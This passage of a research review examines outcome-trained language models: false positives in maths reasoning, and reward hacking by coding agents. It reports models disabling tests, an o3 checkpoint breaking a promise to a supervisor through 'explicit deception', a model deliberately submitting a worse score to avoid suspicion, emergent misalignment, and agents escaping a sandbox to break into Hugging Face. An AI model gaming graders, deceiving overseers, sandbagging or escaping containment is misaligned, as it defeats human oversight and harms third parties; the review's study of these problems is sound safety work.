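A study that finds no performance penalty from process supervision on a maths benchmark doesn't count against Byrnes's forecast, since Byrnes expected little or no penalty at first. The forecast would be less plausible if process-supervised models performed as well as outcome-trained ones on projects lasting weeks, where the auditors knew much less about the work than the model did. It would gain support if the performance gap widened as models became more capable, even with careful auditors and good step labels.

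## Do outcome-trained models reach right answers by unsound reasoning?

Rewarding right answers reinforces much more bad reasoning on problems that a model mostly fails than on problems it can already solve. Suppose a model attempts a hard problem 100 times and reaches the right answer twice by sound reasoning and ten times by guessing. The answer check rewards all twelve equally, so guesses make up 83% of what training reinforces. On an easy problem with 60 sound successes and two correct guesses, guesses make up 3%.

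Training also tends to shift towards harder problems as the model improves. Under DeepSeek's formula, when every attempt at a problem succeeds, none beats the average and the update is zero, so the model can learn only from problems it still sometimes fails.

### Miracle steps

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on about 9,000 maths problems, rewarding only right final answers. Four annotators with advanced training in maths then read its solutions to questions from four benchmarks and sorted the false positives, which reached the right answer by unsound reasoning, into six kinds.

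| Kind of fault | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Divides by x without checking that x isn't zero (it turns out to be 2) | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 | 22 |
| Overgeneralised pattern | Checks n = 1, 2 and 3, then declares a rule true for every n | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writes the right value after confused working, with no derivation | 21 |
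| Unproven assumption | Assumes that the largest triangle is equilateral, which happens to be true | 18 |
| Harmless error | Finds x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

Some of these faults are much more serious than others. In more than half of the cases (the neglected preconditions, overgeneralised patterns and unproven assumptions), the model relied on something true that it hadn't proved. An examiner would take marks off, but one extra line would sometimes repair the solution. A miracle step is more serious because it hides the lack of any solution.

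One of the coincidences involves a process that reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up two units and reflects it in the y-axis. The question gives the point's position after six rounds and asks where it started. The model counted each of the three operations as a round, so it undid two rounds instead of six. It still got the right answer, because two rounds return any point to where it was.

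The annotators judged that 152 of the outcome-trained model's 403 right answers (38%) rested on unsound reasoning. That is nearly twice the 20% that DeepMind measured in 2022 for its answers-only model, but the problems here were much harder and the annotators applied a standard closer to that of a proof.

For larger samples, Mang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge and told it to ignore errors that the model being judged later corrected. The judge missed few of the false positives that the annotators had found, but it was too strict, as the annotators had accepted about a quarter of the solutions it flagged.

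The paper's largest effect is on a score called Verified Pass@1024, which counts a question as solved if at least one of 1,024 attempts has both a right answer and reasoning that the judge accepts. On the 30 questions of AIME 2024, the outcome-trained model scored 26.7%. A model that started from the same weights, but was rewarded for how well its reasoning met a marking scheme written for each problem, scored 62.6%.

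Counting right answers alone, the outcome-trained model scored 31 points higher than its verified score. Much of that gap could come from the number of attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would get a given question right at least once in 1,024 attempts with probability

$$1 - 0.999^{1024} \approx 0.64.$$

The gap therefore reveals little about how often a single right answer is unsound.

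The annotators still rejected the reasoning behind 153 of the second model's 457 right answers, or 33%, and the difference from 38% could be due to chance. Miracle steps did become much rarer, as the judge counted 50 instead of 175. But most of the rise to 62.6% seems to have come from solving more problems.

To find out where miracle steps came from, Mang and colleagues had the outcome-trained model answer each problem without working, and collected its 64 most likely answers. The right answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. On AIME, 64 random guesses would include the right answer about 6% of the time. The right answer was among the model's 64 for 83% of problems where it had used a miracle step, compared with 63% of problems with other kinds of false positive.

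Mang and colleagues suspect that the model memorised some answers during pretraining and jumps to them when a derivation fails, but they acknowledge that they have shown only a correlation. A model that can estimate answers would produce a similar pattern. For one question whose answer is 809, the 64 candidates included 807, 808 and 810, which would be consistent with estimation. Under either explanation, the model had some information about the answer that didn't come from its written reasoning.

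Mang and colleagues also tested four leading models of 2025 on 32 questions. Annotators rejected the reasoning behind 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These rates don't apply to questions in general, because the team had picked questions that its own small model got right at least once in 32 attempts but never soundly. Unsound reasoning could therefore reach the right answer on every question. Some of the failures were mild. Annotators rejected one GPT-5 solution because it ignored the possibility of a zero denominator, and o4-mini wrote so tersely that they sometimes had trouble telling whether its method was valid.

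### Shortcuts on harder problems

Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, tested larger and newer models for a related fault they call solution hacking, in which a model gets the right answer but replaces an essential step with a shortcut, such as guessing, recall or numerical search, that bypasses the ability the problem tests. In one case, a model had to identify a thallium salt that is 81% thallium by mass. It recalled thallium sulfate, confirmed that the percentage matched, and stopped. It never calculated the percentages for the carbonate (87%) or the nitrate (77%), so it hadn't ruled them out.

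A panel of language models judged solutions in maths, physics and chemistry. It found shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% of those to contest problems and 37.4% of those to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark written by experts. These percentages include solutions with wrong answers, even though the definition of a shortcut requires a right one. They also exaggerate the effect of difficulty, because only strong models attempted the easy problems. When only the strongest version of each model family was counted at every level, the rates were 2.2%, 16.1% and 26.3%.

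The rates among right answers are closer to trace error. On the contest and expert problems, the panel found shortcuts behind 8.2% of the right answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 44.1% of those from GPT-4.1, an older model that doesn't reason at length before answering. The rates for the other nine models were between 11.0% and 28.8%.

#### When a search is a proof

Ren and colleagues' main maths example shows that a shortcut can be sound. The task is to find the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplied runs of six consecutive primes until one matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because the model used a search instead of the "intended number-theoretic derivation", and because it verified only that its candidate fitted the given product.

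For this problem, finding primes with the required product is enough to prove the answer. In a smaller version, the product of three consecutive primes is 7,429. Its cube root is about 19.5, and trying primes near that gives 17 × 19 × 23 = 7,429. Every whole number above 1 has only one prime factorisation, so no other three primes can work. The model's search is therefore sound as long as it tested the numbers for primality correctly.

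The paper's rules allow a solver to test candidates when this is an accepted method and the check is conclusive. Ren and colleagues could reply that the problem was meant to test some other skill, but they don't say what the intended derivation is. Their measure depends on what a problem is meant to test, unlike trace error, which depends only on whether the steps are valid. When they ran an ordinary step checker on the same kind of material, it found no wrong step in 15% of the solutions the panel had flagged.

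This problem affects only part of the total. Numerical search and enumeration, where a shortcut is most likely to be conclusive, made up 16% of the shortcuts in maths, while guessed formulas made up 44% and guessed answers 25%. In one example of a guessed formula, a model had to find the longest round trip through 1,038 evenly spaced points on a circle. It stated a formula as a known result, checked it for 4, 6 and 8 points, and used it without proof. These shares are rough, because an earlier version of the judge often disagreed with experts about which kind of shortcut a solution used.

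#### How far to trust the judges

Experts with PhDs labelled 300 solutions, one expert per solution, without seeing the judges' verdicts. The panel of judges agreed with the experts 75% of the time. It missed 39% of the solutions the experts called shortcuts and flagged 17% of those they called clean.

Ren and colleagues conclude that all their rates are lower bounds, but that depends on how common shortcuts are. If the true rate is $h$ and the panel's error rates stay the same, the panel flags

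$$0.61\,h + 0.17\,(1-h)$$

of the solutions. That is less than $h$ only when $h$ is above about 30%. If shortcuts were behind 10% of a model's right answers, the panel would report 21%.

The error rates aren't constant, since the panel flagged only 2.2% of solutions to easy problems. The experts' sample also contained more borderline cases than usual, because Ren and colleagues deliberately included many solutions that an earlier judge had flagged. When they corrected that judge's rates for this sampling, the estimates rose, from 31% to about 37% in maths for the three strongest models at the time. The lower-bound claim is therefore reasonable for the whole collection but unsafe for a model with a low rate, such as Gemini.

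#### Maths against other subjects

The experts found more shortcuts in maths (46%) than in chemistry (33%) or physics (27%), although Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind had expected right answers to be a better guide to sound reasoning in maths than elsewhere. The form of the answers partly explains this. The experts flagged 42% of solutions to the maths questions in Humanity's Last Exam, but only 16% on PHYBench, a set of hard physics problems. Ren and colleagues suggest that whole numbers are easier to guess and check than the formulas that physics problems often ask for.

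That fits an explanation based on the odds of guessing correctly better than one based on the subject. It also gives some support to Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI, who thought that maths might overstate the problem of false positives. But physics and chemistry exams don't test DeepMind's forecast, which was mainly about tasks such as pleasing a user.

### When people grade the whole solution

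Human graders have also found high rates of unsound reasoning behind right answers to contest problems. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) reports on 146 olympiad-type problems that ask for a single answer. The models got 117 right, but the graders found sound reasoning behind only 58 of these, or 49.6%. In one of the three groups of problems, none of the models' 13 right answers had sound reasoning.

Some of this reflects the standard used to judge the reasoning. An olympiad problem that asks for every function with some property has a short answer, and most of the work is proving that there are no others. A model that tries a few simple functions, finds one that works and declares it the only one has answered correctly but done little of the mathematics. Mang and colleagues print a solution of this kind, in which the model tried two pairs of functions that failed, found the right pair without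 explanation, and checked it only for n = 1.

Ren and colleagues cite a similar result from IneqMath, a benchmark of inequality problems, where top models' accuracy drops substantially when graders check every step.

*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent count, which used easier material and a language model as the judge. The solutions, about 1,000 in all, came from Qwen3-8B with its long reasoning mode switched off. Of the 388 with the right answer, exactly half contained at least one wrong step. Only 18% of the steps in those 388 solutions were wrong, so the typical flawed solution was mostly correct. The judge assessed each step separately, so a mistake the model later corrected may have counted. The judge also passed every step of 18 solutions with wrong answers, which suggests it overlooked some mistakes.

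The pattern extends to questions about images. *ContextRL* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that false positives were common during training on pictures, diagrams and geometry problems.

### The case that answer rewards improve reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that rewarding only answers makes the reasoning more correct as well. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that a sound trace ends in the right answer, $\beta$ the chance that an unsound one does, $p$ the share of attempts that are sound, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards. With many attempts per question, the average training weights are

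$$\text{sound: } \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \qquad\qquad \text{unsound: } \frac{-p\,(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}.$$

If sound traces succeed more often than unsound ones, the sound ones get a positive weight and the unsound ones a negative weight. Training should therefore make sound reasoning more common, even though nobody checks the reasoning.

This holds even on the invented hard problem, where lucky guesses made up 83% of the right answers. Two of the 100 attempts were sound, so $p$ is 0.02, and both succeeded, so $\alpha$ is 1. Ten of the 98 unsound attempts succeeded, so $\beta$ is about 0.10, and $\sigma$ is about 0.32. The sound attempts get an average weight of +2.7. The ten lucky guesses also get +2.7 each, but the 88 failures bring the average for unsound attempts down to −0.06.

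But a model can't guarantee a sound trace, because any derivation it attempts may fail. Suppose 80 of the 100 attempts were derivations, of which two worked, and 20 were guesses, of which ten were right. The average weight is then −0.3 for attempting a derivation and +1.2 for guessing. Unless the model can learn what set the two good derivations apart from the 78 bad ones, training will push it towards guessing, which is consistent with the theorem.

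Guesses that usually fail would become less common as the model got better at derivations. Memorised answers are more of a problem. If recall always gives the right answer, $\beta$ approaches $\alpha$, both weights shrink to zero, and an answer check no longer favours the derivation. Wen and colleagues accept that their assumption can fail this way, when a bias left over from pretraining happens to produce right answers, and that training could then reinforce incorrect reasoning.

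#### What happened in training

In their main experiment, Wen and colleagues compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B, which had learned only to predict text, with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after outcome training on maths. Given up to 1,024 attempts at each question, the base model caught up with the trained one in right answers. When they counted only right answers with sound reasoning, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The 2025 result is the stronger evidence because that exam took place after Qwen2.5's training data was collected, so the model couldn't have memorised the answers.

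The advantage was less clear on two easier benchmarks, where the untrained model also soon reached sound solutions. There was no improvement on Minerva, which has many physics problems and answers in freer formats.

A model can produce more sound solutions just by getting more answers right, so this comparison doesn't directly measure trace error, the share of right answers with incorrect reasoning. Wen and colleagues measured trace error in their own run of the same training recipe and found that it fell steadily from the first steps, on both easy and hard training questions.

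Flawed reasoning became less common only slowly, however. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easy questions correctly on nearly every attempt, yet a substantial fraction of those solutions still contained flawed reasoning. Easy questions would then provide little further correction, since an answer check can't distinguish between attempts that all succeed. On the hard questions, accuracy rose faster than the quality of the reasoning behind the right answers.

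The judge was a small model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate a later version of R1, so it may overlook some of the same errors as the outcome-trained models it was judging. Wen and colleagues ran it several times on each solution and applied lenient, strict and majority rules, and the trained model kept its advantage on AIME under all three. They also checked some of the judge's verdicts on the hardest problems by hand.

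### What was there before training

*FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper by a different team, found no such improvement. It tracked Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a smaller model specialised in maths, through outcome training on a similar set of problems. The model's accuracy rose steadily, but the share of right answers with flawed reasoning stayed at about 30%.

A constant share of unsound reasoning among right answers can support either side. Suppose accuracy rises from 20% to 60% of attempts, and 30% of right answers are reached by unsound reasoning throughout. Sound solutions rise from 14% to 42% of attempts, so the model has become much better at maths, but it also produces three times as many convincing wrong arguments, since right answers with unsound reasoning rise from 6% to 18%.

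The two studies differ in model size, earlier training and judge, and any of these could explain the disagreement. Ding and colleagues report that many judges are too critical and flag things like an unsimplified fraction. If a judge flags a fixed share of good solutions, the measured trace error can't fall below that share, however much the reasoning improves.

They also examined three models that developers might use as a starting point, including the 7-billion-parameter model before its outcome training. Between 20% and 40% of these models' right answers already had flawed reasoning. In the base model, at least, later outcome training can't have caused the flaws. Selection for right answers could still have contributed, since a model's pretraining text may include solutions that other models wrote and someone kept because the answers were right.

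When Ding and colleagues sorted problems by how often a model got them right, flawed reasoning was most common on the problems it rarely solved. This matches the arithmetic of the invented example. It also suggests one way trace error could stay level during training. As a model masters some problems, it starts getting its first right answers on harder ones, where flawed reasoning is more common.

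The reward still affects whether the flaws persist. In another trial, Ding and colleagues gave flawed solutions with right answers the same low reward as wrong answers. The model improved more slowly at first but ended with clearly better scores on AIME 2024. They conclude that flawed solutions help a model early on, when it can't yet produce sound ones, and hold it back later.

The evidence so far suggests that most of the unsound reasoning in outcome-trained maths models was present before outcome training, and that the training removes it slowly or not at all. Results from human graders now give good support to Lightman and colleagues' statement that these models "regularly" reach right answers by incorrect reasoning, at least for competition problems. There is less support for the claim that outcome training causes the incorrect reasoning. Trace error did not clearly rise from start to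 finish in either of these two runs. The best example of training making the working worse is still the arithmetic in *STaR* that gradually became meaningless.

#### Guessing instead of giving up

Ren and colleagues conjecture that outcome training causes shortcuts, and they call for a controlled experiment. They reason that an answer check gives a wrong answer and an admission of failure the same reward, so a model that is stuck loses no reward by guessing. One model in their collection wrote that it would "bet on a small solution I missed" before proposing an answer.

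Their experiment with prompts fits this idea. They told three models to avoid shortcuts and allowed them to say that they couldn't solve a problem rigorously. Under the strictest prompt, the models declined 22.5% of the problems, and accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. The share of problems answered correctly without shortcuts fell much less, from 34.7% to 31.3%. More than half of the lost correct answers had therefore come from shortcuts, which the models mostly couldn't replace with derivations.

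On contest maths, one of the milder prompts raised the share of right answers without shortcuts from 51.9% to 56.2%. On these problems, the models could sometimes derive an answer properly but hadn't done so until told to. Neither result shows where the habit came from, because ordinary text also contains plenty of guessing and few examples of people declining to answer.

Comparisons between successive versions of the same model are also inconclusive. The share of solutions with shortcuts fell from 49.5% to 37.0% over three versions of GPT-5 and from 20.7% to 13.4% over three versions of Gemini Pro. For Claude Opus, it fell from 50.3% to 20.4% and then rose to 35.2% in version 4.8. If each version had more outcome training than the last, the falls would be evidence against the conjecture, but newer models also solve more problems and so have less need to guess.

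### Answers that don't depend on the working

Checking a model's answers can improve its written reasoning only if the answers depend on that reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* by comparing the same models before and after outcome training on 40 kinds of puzzle.

The first measure cuts off a reasoning trace at each point and makes the model answer immediately. If the model is already as confident in its final answer near the start of the trace as at the end, the rest of the trace made no difference. The second measure deletes the answer from the trace and gives what remains to another language model, once with the question and once without it. If that model gives the same answer both times, the trace contains enough information to determine an answer.

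Outcome training generally made a 3-billion-parameter model's answers more accurate, but it reduced the first measure on 19 of the 40 tasks and the second on 17. By the end of training, the reasoning trace had almost no effect on the answer in 18 tasks. The two measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

Yu and colleagues then trained the same model to answer without writing any reasoning. On the tasks where both measures had ended up low, this version did about as well as the one that wrote reasoning, or better. When the model doesn't need its written reasoning to reach the answer, a wrong step doesn't lower the reward, so rewarding the answer doesn't train the model to correct that step.

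Neither measure checks whether the steps are valid. A trace that cancels the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 could score highly on both if the model really used that trick. The models were also small, and they could learn to solve many of the puzzles without written working, which is much less likely for a hard competition problem.

On matrix puzzles, the model's accuracy could improve while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan, with none of the operations carried out. On geometry problems, the trained model calculated slopes, line equations and a point of intersection, and its accuracy and reasoning both improved.

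## Did outcome-trained models learn to exploit their graders?

Programming gives a model more to exploit than maths does, because tests rarely cover every input and a model working as an agent may be able to edit them. Adding tests improves coverage. A developer can test a function that simplifies fractions made of two-digit numbers on all 90 × 90 = 8,100 possible inputs, but with 64-bit numbers there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A program that goes wrong on one input in a million would pass a thousand random tests 99.9% of the time. Adding tests doesn't help if the model can rewrite the test file.

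The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes fabricated reasoning behind a right answer as typical of reasoning tasks, and rewriting tests as typical of agents that write code. If Ought's forecast about gaming was right, it should have come true first in coding agents.

### Two hacks that spread during training

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (March 2025) reports that a reasoning model of the same class as o1 and o3-mini learned to exploit its graders during training. The model received partly finished code and had to make all the unit tests pass, alternating between written thoughts and actions such as editing a file. In one example, the code for a build tool was missing. The model found that a few lines in a configuration file would make the test program skip every test, and it added those lines instead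 of writing the tool.

The model learned two hacks that affected nearly all of its training environments. Each time, the hacking rate rose sharply, then fell sharply once the team noticed and fixed the bugs by hand. The rise matches the earlier toy calculation of a test-editing trick, and so does the fall, because a fix removes the reward for the trick.

"Nearly all" describes how many environments the hacks affected, not what share of attempts used them or how often OpenAI's finished products cheat.

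The model often wrote out its plan in its reasoning trace, in phrases such as "Let's hack", so these hacks were not lucky accidents like cancelling the sixes in 16/64. OpenAI used another model, GPT-4o, to look for hacking, and it caught far more when it could read the reasoning trace than when it saw only the actions. OpenAI also reported, without giving figures, that its more capable models had become better at exploiting flaws in their tasks and rewards, as Ought had expected.

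### How often finished models cheat

Cheating rates for finished models depend heavily on the test conditions. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), Von Arx, Chan and Barnes of the evaluator METR counted hacks by OpenAI's o3 on two sets of software and research tasks, RE-Bench and HCAST. They found hacks in 39 of 128 runs (30%) on RE-Bench, but in only 8 of 1,087 (0.7%) on HCAST. On RE-Bench, o3 could read the code that computed its score, which it couldn't do on most HCAST tasks. The researchers thought this was the likely reason for the difference.

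*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the tests in existing programming benchmarks so that they contradict the written instructions. A model can pass only by violating the instructions, so the pass rate serves as the cheating rate and no one has to judge what counts as cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one version built from real software bugs. Because honest work always fails on these tasks, that rate is closer to a worst case than to an estimate for ordinary use. Some of the passes may also be innocent, because programmers sometimes treat a test as the more reliable statement of what the user wants.

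Newer models still exploit their graders. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden set of tests. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview gained unauthorised access to the right answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

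None of these results shows where the behaviour came from, because finished models have gone through several kinds of training and their training data includes a lot of human writing about how to get around tests.

### One model at four stages of training

Researchers can test whether training is the cause by comparing the same model at different stages. A team from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a lab that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, did this with o3 in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026). They took four checkpoints, or saved copies of the model, from a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The results therefore describe o3 in development, not the version that OpenAI released.

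The experiment was designed to measure reward-seeking, defined as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A model can hack without seeking reward, for example if it has learned a habit of skipping difficult tests. If it writes good code because it expects a grader to check, it is seeking reward but not hacking. Ought's forecast didn't distinguish between seeking high scores and repeating behaviour that had earned them, but this experiment tests for seeking.

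When the grader rewards what the user wants, a model that serves the grader behaves the same way as one that serves the user, so observing a model's behaviour rarely shows which it is doing. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model believed and checked whether its behaviour changed to match.

They had a language model write thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, set in an invented world. In this world OpenAI's automatic grader might prefer single quotation marks in code, while OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. They trained one copy of a checkpoint on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents described what each party wanted but never showed an AI complying. Both copies then did ordinary coding tasks. If $R$ is the share of programs that use single quotation marks, the measure is

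$$R(\text{grader wants single, leadership double}) - R(\text{grader wants double, leadership single}).$$

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The method needs documents that describe an opposing party, because it failed in early trials where they described only one party's preference. One model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. A model that followed a grader's preference might likewise be assuming that users shared it.

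The full experiment had four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented EU regulation. It used 36 trained copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of parties, three choices of coding style and two directions. Højmark and colleagues ran them all on 14 coding evaluations.

From the earliest checkpoint to the latest, the model increasingly sided with the grader against each of the other three parties. Its choices between two parties other than the grader, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that the shift toward the grader happened because later checkpoints had absorbed the documents better, or reasoned for longer and so recalled them more often. Either effect should also have strengthened any preference the model had between users and leadership.

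The increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations, but smaller and less consistent on the other two. In one of those two, the model solves programming exercises as an agent, which makes the weaker result important because exploiting the grader matters most with agents. The researchers suggest that the model may have recalled the documents less often in those two evaluations.

#### Keeping a promise

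They then tested honesty instead of coding style. In this evaluation, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will never use a certain file-editing tool, but it needs the tool to complete the task. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and leaders who demand honesty. The other set described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished by any means. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

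| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing increased the odds of a broken promise by a factor of about 2 for the early checkpoint and 68 for the late one.

Before it saw any documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate. Documents describing the grader as rewarding completion changed little, while those describing it as rewarding honesty nearly eliminated the behaviour. The early checkpoint broke its promise much less often after either set of documents. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made it more salient. If so, that was enough to restrain the early checkpoint, whereas the late one was restrained only when told that the grader rewarded honesty.

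In one transcript, which the researchers picked as a striking case, the late checkpoint notes that the leadership condemns broken commitments and that the tests will fail if it keeps its word. It calls its plan "explicit deception" and carries it out. The gap between early and late checkpoints was similar on a second evaluation, where the model could avoid trouble by falsifying a regulatory report.

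By contrast, some simpler tests, in which the prompt contained clues about the grader, showed almost no difference between two checkpoints from the run. Both acted to please the grader in 39% to 42% of these tests. For example, a user asked for an odd number while a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. Højmark and colleagues put less weight on these tests because a model may recognise them as tests and choose whatever answer it thinks will look good.

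#### Models that learned to edit tests

The same method gave a clearer result on two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety lab, had trained on coding tasks. Redwood rewarded the models for passing unit tests and did not supervise the process, and both learned to change the test files. Højmark and colleagues compared each with the original model, this time on whether it built lists in one line or with a loop. The gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

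The documents never mentioned editing tests, and the style of a list has nothing to do with it, so at least the first model had learned something broader than how to edit tests. Apart from the measurement, Redwood's impression was that this model had picked up reward-seeking faster than the Kimi model. But nobody trained a third copy as a control, on the same tasks with tests it couldn't edit, so the increase might come from reinforcement learning in general and not from the cheating.

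#### A replication that failed

The o3 results come from one training run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after its training on verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect.

The null result on Olmo counts against the idea that any training on outcomes produces reward-seeking, but it is unclear how much. Højmark and colleagues needed many rounds of adjustment to make their documents work, and they warn that a null result on a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the set-up was poor. Olmo's training may also have been too short or too narrow to produce reward-seeking, or its tests may have left less to exploit.

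### When reward-seeking should spread

The variety of the training tasks might explain why only some runs produce reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, presents a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

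Suppose a model can earn full reward on each kind of task in two ways. It can follow a habit that works only on that kind of task, which it already does in one attempt in ten. Or it can work out what the grader rewards, which works on every kind of task, but it tries this only once in 100,000 attempts. Each round of training doubles the weight of whatever earned reward, and the developers can run at most 20 rounds.

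If there is only one kind of task, both strategies double 20 times, and the habit stays 10,000 times as common. If there are ten kinds of task with two rounds each, each habit doubles only twice, but working out what the grader wants still doubles 20 times and ends up about 26 times as common as any one habit.

In an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, enough variety in training can also make reward-seeking dominant by the end, however rare it is at the start.

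But variety should also favour trying to do what the user asked, since that, like reward-seeking, earns reward on every task with a good test. The two strategies earn the same reward unless the grader is wrong, in which case reward-seeking earns more, so variety would be most dangerous in combination with flawed graders. The prediction also needs testing on large training runs by people outside this circle, since Alexander Meinke of Apollo both supervised the o3 study and co-wrote the framework.

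### From cheating on tests to wider misbehaviour

Jonathan Uesato, who had led DeepMind's 2022 comparison, later helped study what happens after a model learns to cheat, this time at Anthropic. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues taught a model about possible hacks through synthetic documents or prompts, then trained it on coding environments that Anthropic used to train its own models.

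The model learned to hack and also began to misbehave in ways that the training had never directly rewarded, such as pretending to be aligned, cooperating with malicious actors and trying to sabotage research code. This goes beyond the concern Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind raised in 2022, that training would reinforce tampering itself. But the researchers had told the model about the hacks, so the experiment shows what can follow from hacking but not how often ordinary training would lead to such behavior.

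Much less of the wider misbehaviour appeared when the training prompts described hacking as acceptable. This may be because exploiting the tests with permission isn't disobedience, so the behaviour generalised less to worse things.

Results from other settings are milder. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), at the UK's AI Security Institute, followed up the Anthropic study outside a company's production environments. Their paper, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, found some of the same effect, as its title indicates. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned hacks suited to particular contexts and sometimes found new ones in unfamiliar environments, but did not become more broadly misaligned. Mainly, a tendency to pursue success or reward when that was fairly easy carried over.

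Ought's forecast about gaming doesn't require a model to become malicious, so the milder outcome is enough to support it, but not Ought's further conclusion that such systems could lead to AI takeover.

Paul Christiano, whom Ought's founders had credited with many of the ideas in their essay, warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" in a Toronto lecture series in November 2026, *Forbes Australia* reported. He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

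This is the same mechanism that Ought described, but on a much shorter timescale than the decades it had in mind. Because Christiano helped shape the original argument, the warning doesn't independently confirm it. The evidence from training is much stronger for Christiano's premise about gaming than for the step from gaming to takeover.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their supposedly isolated environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Whoever Defines the Reward Defines the Intelligence* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that OpenAI had loosened some of the usual restrictions to see what the models could do. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

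That motive is close to what Højmark and colleagues measured in o3. A model that earned reward in training by working out what the grader checks might well look for the grader in an evaluation too, even if doing so causes others some harm. The incident shows that agents will take serious, unauthorised actions to get that information.

The break-in doesn't show that training had rewarded such behavior. An evaluation measures a model without updating it, so the break-in wasn't reinforced, and nobody compared these agents with versions from earlier in their training. The evaluation was also testing the agents' ability to break into computers. A model with no particular tendency to target graders might still infer that the scoring rules would help it complete its assigned task. The number of agents involved adds little evidence, because they communicated with one another and so were not independent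 cases.

### Are faulty tests to blame?

A sceptic could accept all these findings but blame the tests rather than outcome rewards. OpenAI's two hacks ended when staff fixed the bugs. METR found that o3 hacked about 40 times as often on the tasks where it could read the scoring code. A perfect test would not reward tricks, so training would not reinforce them. On this view, developers need better engineering, such as test files that the model can't edit and a grader that runs on a separate computer.

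Ought could agree with nearly all of this, because its argument began from the premise that measures are imperfect, and flawed tests are part of its explanation. The dispute is over whether developers can make the tests good enough, and the record on that is mixed. Vendrov had hoped that such failures would be predictable and that developers could guard against them. OpenAI did stop both hacks, but only after each had spread, and fixing one didn't keep the model from finding another. OpenAI concluded that designing robust rewards is "remarkably hard".

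Keeping tests secret helps prevent models from exploiting them, but GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to get information about hidden tests. A developer could stop giving feedback on those submissions, but that would also make honest work harder.

Security also doesn't help with requirements that the tests leave out, such as users wanting code that other people can read and that doesn't break something elsewhere. Wang and colleagues call the reward a compression of what people want, in which very different pieces of work get the same score. They also call reward hacking inevitable, which is too strong, because an answer check on a sum can capture almost everything people want, though tests for most software miss a lot.

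Better tests might also come too late for a model that has already learned to seek reward. If it correctly predicts what an improved grader will reward, it earns full reward, and training doesn't push it to change. Højmark and colleagues make this point about varied training data as well. The late o3 checkpoint kept its promises when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so a developer who tested it while it held that belief would have seen a fairly honest model.

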